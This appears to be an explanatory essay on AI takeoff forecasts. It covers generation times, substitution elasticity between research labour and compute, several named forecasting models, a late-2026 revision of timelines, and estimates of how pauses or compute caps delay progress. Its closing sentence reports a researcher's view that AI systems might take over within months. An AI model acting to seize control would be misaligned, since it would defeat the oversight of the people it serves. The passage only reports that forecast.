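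The models of explosive growth above treat feedback as continuous, with every small improvement in A immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, a lab has to design, train and deploy a better AI model before that model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total duration of all the cycles is finite. The gains must also add up without limit, but they needn't get larger. In the table, A doubles every cycle.

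| Generation time | First four cycles, in months | Time for infinitely many cycles | Growth in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Infinite | Twofold a year |
| The nth cycle takes 12/n months | 12, 6, 4, 3 | Infinite | Keeps accelerating but is always finite |
| Halves every cycle | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months | Infinite after 24 months |
| Halves until it reaches one month | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite | Accelerates, then settles at about 4,000-fold a year |

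If each cycle brought a larger gain than the last, A could accelerate even with a constant generation time, but it would still be finite at every date. A singularity in the continuous models may therefore correspond to very fast but finite growth in reality.

Ord considers the pattern in the last row plausible. Automation would first shorten the cycle and speed up growth, which would then stay at a high, steady rate until A approached some ceiling. This would hardly be reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

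Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the cycle. A lab whose training became 30 times as efficient could finish its next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought argues that if each run is somewhat faster than the last, training time could approach zero, so it would delay an explosion but not prevent it. The second row of the table shows that a shrinking cycle isn't always enough for a singularity, though progress could still become extremely fast. Ord also expects every loop to have some minimum length.

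Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains soon run out unless the rest improves too. Hardware has the highest returns to research, but its cycles are long. Nvidia has released a new generation of AI chips about every two years, so Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation spans only about three generations at that pace. Unless AI greatly shortens chip development, the explosion would probably come later than their continuous model predicts.

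Early data on an acceleration can't show whether it will become explosive. A's monthly growth rate could rise from 10% to 20% to 30%, and keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever, without A ever becoming infinite. In many economic models, though, those first three months would look like the start of a singularity. An elasticity above 1 is evidence that the loop is accelerating now, but a later bottleneck can still lower the elasticity. Ord recommends that AI companies also report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so that outsiders can see how quickly the cycle is shortening and whether it is nearing a minimum.

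## How takeoff forecasts treat bottlenecks

Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves once AI does most or all AI research. Some forecasters measure it as the time between two milestones, such as fully automated AI research and AI far better than any person. Others measure how much progress happens in a year. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a takeoff that added five orders of magnitude in one year would achieve what takes five years at that rate.

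Forecasts also measure takeoff from different starting points. One that starts when AI can do a fifth of research tasks will give a longer takeoff than one that starts when AI can do all of them, even if both give the same date for every milestone.

### Models built around compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was the first detailed attempt to include most of the channels at once. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model splits software and hardware research into many tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do, experimental compute and inference compute together determine research effort. The research law turns that effort into better software, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the tasks.

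The main bottleneck setting in Davidson's model is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year with no feedback, a 100-fold gap takes two years to cross and a 10,000-fold gap takes four. Feedback shortens both times, but with a wider gap people have to do the remaining tasks for longer. With its original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than expected, and updated data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

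*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, covers the whole economy. In it, investment buys compute, which makes AI more capable. AI then takes over more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Research on hardware and software increases the effective compute that each dollar buys. Rapidly expanding the stock of chips or other capital costs extra, which slows the loop even when investors want to spend.

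In Epoch AI's model, the default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, so tasks are complements. If we ignore capital and apply the formula for Baumol's slow tasks, unlimited AI labour on 90% of tasks could raise output at most 370-fold if all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and 37-fold if none do. At σ = 0.5, these limits fall to 100-fold and 10-fold. The model has an optional setting for whether displaced workers move to other tasks, and at these values it affects the limit more than the choice between 0.5 and 0.61 does.

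### A software explosion at σ = 1

Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 report for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, leaves out hardware growth and holds experimental compute fixed. Its scenario starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

Three numbers determine the result:

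- **The initial speed-up** in software progress is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research, r,** are between 0.4 and 3.6 after an adjustment for fixed compute, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits of software** is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero.

Davidson and Houlden drew these values at random many times and found about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years' worth would. Without the limit, growth would be faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

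The report multiplies labour by compute, each raised to a power, so σ is 1. The table shows the results of replacing that product with the CES formula, using the median speed-up and r, equal weights for labour and compute, and a limit ten orders of magnitude away. For comparison, Davidson and Houlden take the recent pace of software progress to be one doubling every three months, or four a year.

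| σ | Speed-up at the start | Software doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.83 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 |

At σ = 0.7, the acceleration is almost over within nine months, because extra labour adds very little and ideas keep getting harder to find. Almost all of the forecast explosion therefore depends on σ being close to 1, or on better algorithms reducing the compute that experiments need, which this calculation leaves out.

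Davidson and Houlden based the first row of the table on surveys as well as the formula, and researchers who guess at a speed-up have presumably already allowed for scarce chips. Five researchers estimated a 2- to 20-fold gain in overall progress. In another set of interviews, researchers thought a tenth of the compute would make them 40% slower. That implies an elasticity of only about 0.22 with respect to compute, far below compute's share of research budgets. If the interviewees are right, abundant labour is worth more than company spending suggests.

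### Coding, research taste and experiments

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, divides research labour into two skills. Coding determines how quickly a lab can set up experiments. Research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and interpreting results, determines how much the lab learns from each experiment. Limited compute constrains the two skills differently.

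The model combines human and AI coders through a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula over coding tasks. As coding gets faster, the lab runs short of chips for experiments, so further gains in coding matter less and less. Better research taste isn't limited in this way, because it raises the value of every experiment the chips can support. The model in effect multiplies the number of experiments by the value of each, so for taste it behaves as if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 1.

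*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* follows progress through several milestones:

- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher's taste and can take over all the research.
- Superintelligence is ahead of the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best person and the median professional.

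After the second milestone, the fastest takeoffs usually need taste to improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is the r > 1 condition again, applied to taste alone. If it fails, progress can fizzle out until the lab gets more chips. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three years. The model's figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the second figure mostly because the model has no feedback loop through chip design, chip production or the wider economy.

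| Model | What can grow | How inputs combine | σ or its equivalent | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Software, hardware and spending on compute | Research tasks, with experimental compute | Gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation | A wider gap lengthens takeoff |
| *GATE* | Software, hardware and investment | Tasks across the economy, with costs for rapid expansion | 0.61 | At 0.5, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated falls from 370-fold to 100-fold |
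| Forethought | Software only | Product of labour and fixed experimental compute | 1 | At 0.7, about 5 doublings in the first year instead of 22 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Software and compute | Compute limits the gain from coding; taste multiplies the value of experiments | No single σ; effectively 1 for taste | Less speed-up from partial automation delayed full coding automation by 3–5 years |

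The last entry refers to the change from the project's previous model. With median settings, that model had AI matching the best human coders in 2027 or 2028, and the new one moved this to 2032. The forecasters attribute most of the shift to better modeling of automated research rather than to new evidence. The better modeling made them less optimistic about how much partial automation helps.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added another bottleneck to the takeoff model. Previously, a better algorithm improved the simulated AI immediately. The update required the simulated lab to train a new AI system before it could benefit from the algorithm, which slowed takeoff somewhat. Brendan Halstead suspected that real research has more steps of this kind, so he added a 25% chance that takeoff would last at least six months, regardless of the simulation's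 result.

### The November 2026 revision

Forecasts of when the automated coder would arrive had already been getting earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, it moved to November 2027. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before then led to a much larger revision.

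*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. METR had guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the probability of an effect that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

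To speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, AI has to raise research labour 4.9-fold if σ is 1 and about ninefold if σ is 0.7, assuming labour has a third of the weight in research. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift in the spring, so the 1.7 estimate is easier to believe if compute is a fairly weak bottleneck.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

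| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

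Unlike the first three methods, the last includes further speed-up from automation. It also selects for runs in which AI already has good research taste. In the median selected run, AI matched the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Kirgis and colleagues' observation that agents discarded good hypotheses after weak tests. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. When Lifland and co-authors also required the AI effect to have been only 1.2 in May, the forecast was later than February.

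I would not treat these as five independent confirmations, because several use the same company's data. The starting figure of 1.7 is also less certain than it appears. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. Taking 80% of each in the same way gives an AI effect between 1.08 and 2.3, and the low end would not be at all surprising under the model.

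Measuring today's uplift more precisely would not settle the question of bottlenecks. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* calculates that a researcher whose code output rises eightfold becomes 2.83 times as productive at σ = 1, and that this figure barely changes at other values of σ. If coding and other work are complements (σ < 1), researchers shift time away from coding, so each hour of coding must have sped up more than eightfold. But the extra code is worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel. Forecasters who disagree about σ can therefore agree on current uplift and still expect very different effects from the next hundredfold increase in AI labour.

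Lifland and co-authors tried changing both the settings and the structure of their model but could not establish why it had missed the acceleration.

### Six weeks of delay, three days of effect

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

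The small number comes from the assumption that researchers keep running experiments with their existing models during the delay, and that the run starting in January can use whatever they have learned since November. The lab loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. Losing two to three days out of 42 means that research went about 5–7% slower, ignoring compounding. If pretraining were a strict bottleneck, so that nothing else could advance without it, the lab would lose all 42 days.

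Other restrictions have been run through the same model, some of them in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the results depend heavily on which input is restricted.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before it helps with research | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher; 37 days to superintelligence |
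| Every new model waits 60 days | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher; 126 days to superintelligence |

Because every model has a waiting period, the lost time adds up over the whole takeoff. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse.

Restricting compute has a far larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company currently uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would cut it by more than three quarters. The forecasters who expect the fastest takeoff therefore also assume that research compute matters a great deal. They expect fast progress because companies have so much of that compute and because research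 taste lets them use it better.

The two-to-three-day figure probably understates the delay, though Lifland thinks only slightly. The understatement would be larger if some ideas, perhaps including scale-dependent algorithms, show their value only in a full-sized run, because the lab would then learn about them six weeks late. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also points out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would slow the research that Lifland assumes continues. Still, a limit on pretraining alone leaves other ways to improve models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits based on how well models predict text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's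 weaknesses.

### Forecasts of a slower course

Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That equals about one year of growth in effective compute at recent rates. The figure matches the ceiling that Epoch AI researchers derived from manufacturing data, so this forecast is as sensitive to σ as Davidson and Houlden's.

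Other slow forecasts rely on inputs growing more slowly, whatever σ is. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, takeoff would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before allowing for automated research, they expected an even later takeoff because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow. The METR report has since greatly weakened the argument from pace. The argument from compute is still open, because a lab that depends on a growing supply of chips would slow down if investors stopped paying for them.

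None of these models gives data much explicit treatment. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland's August forecast added time in case synthetic data proves a poor replacement for human data. That forecast's median for the arrival of the automated coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. Halstead suggested that a lack of trustworthiness and sound judgement in AI could become the bottleneck instead. If trustworthiness and judgement are complements to technical skill and improve more slowly, coding uplift would level off even as models became better programmers.

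Growth in hardware makes the very slow forecasts less plausible, because a low σ in software research limits progress only while the number of chips stays the same. A takeoff that stalls for lack of chips can resume when AI helps design and build more of them, so Halstead capped many simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years, though these caps are guesses.

Forecasters who stress deployment are often predicting AI's effect on the economy rather than the pace of AI progress itself. Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, with σ at 0.3, is one example. Chan and colleagues take a software explosion seriously, but accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress in general, because physical experiments, new supply chains and regulation all take time. Software could therefore take off in 2027 while most of the economy changes slowly for years.

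Forecasts still differed widely in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.
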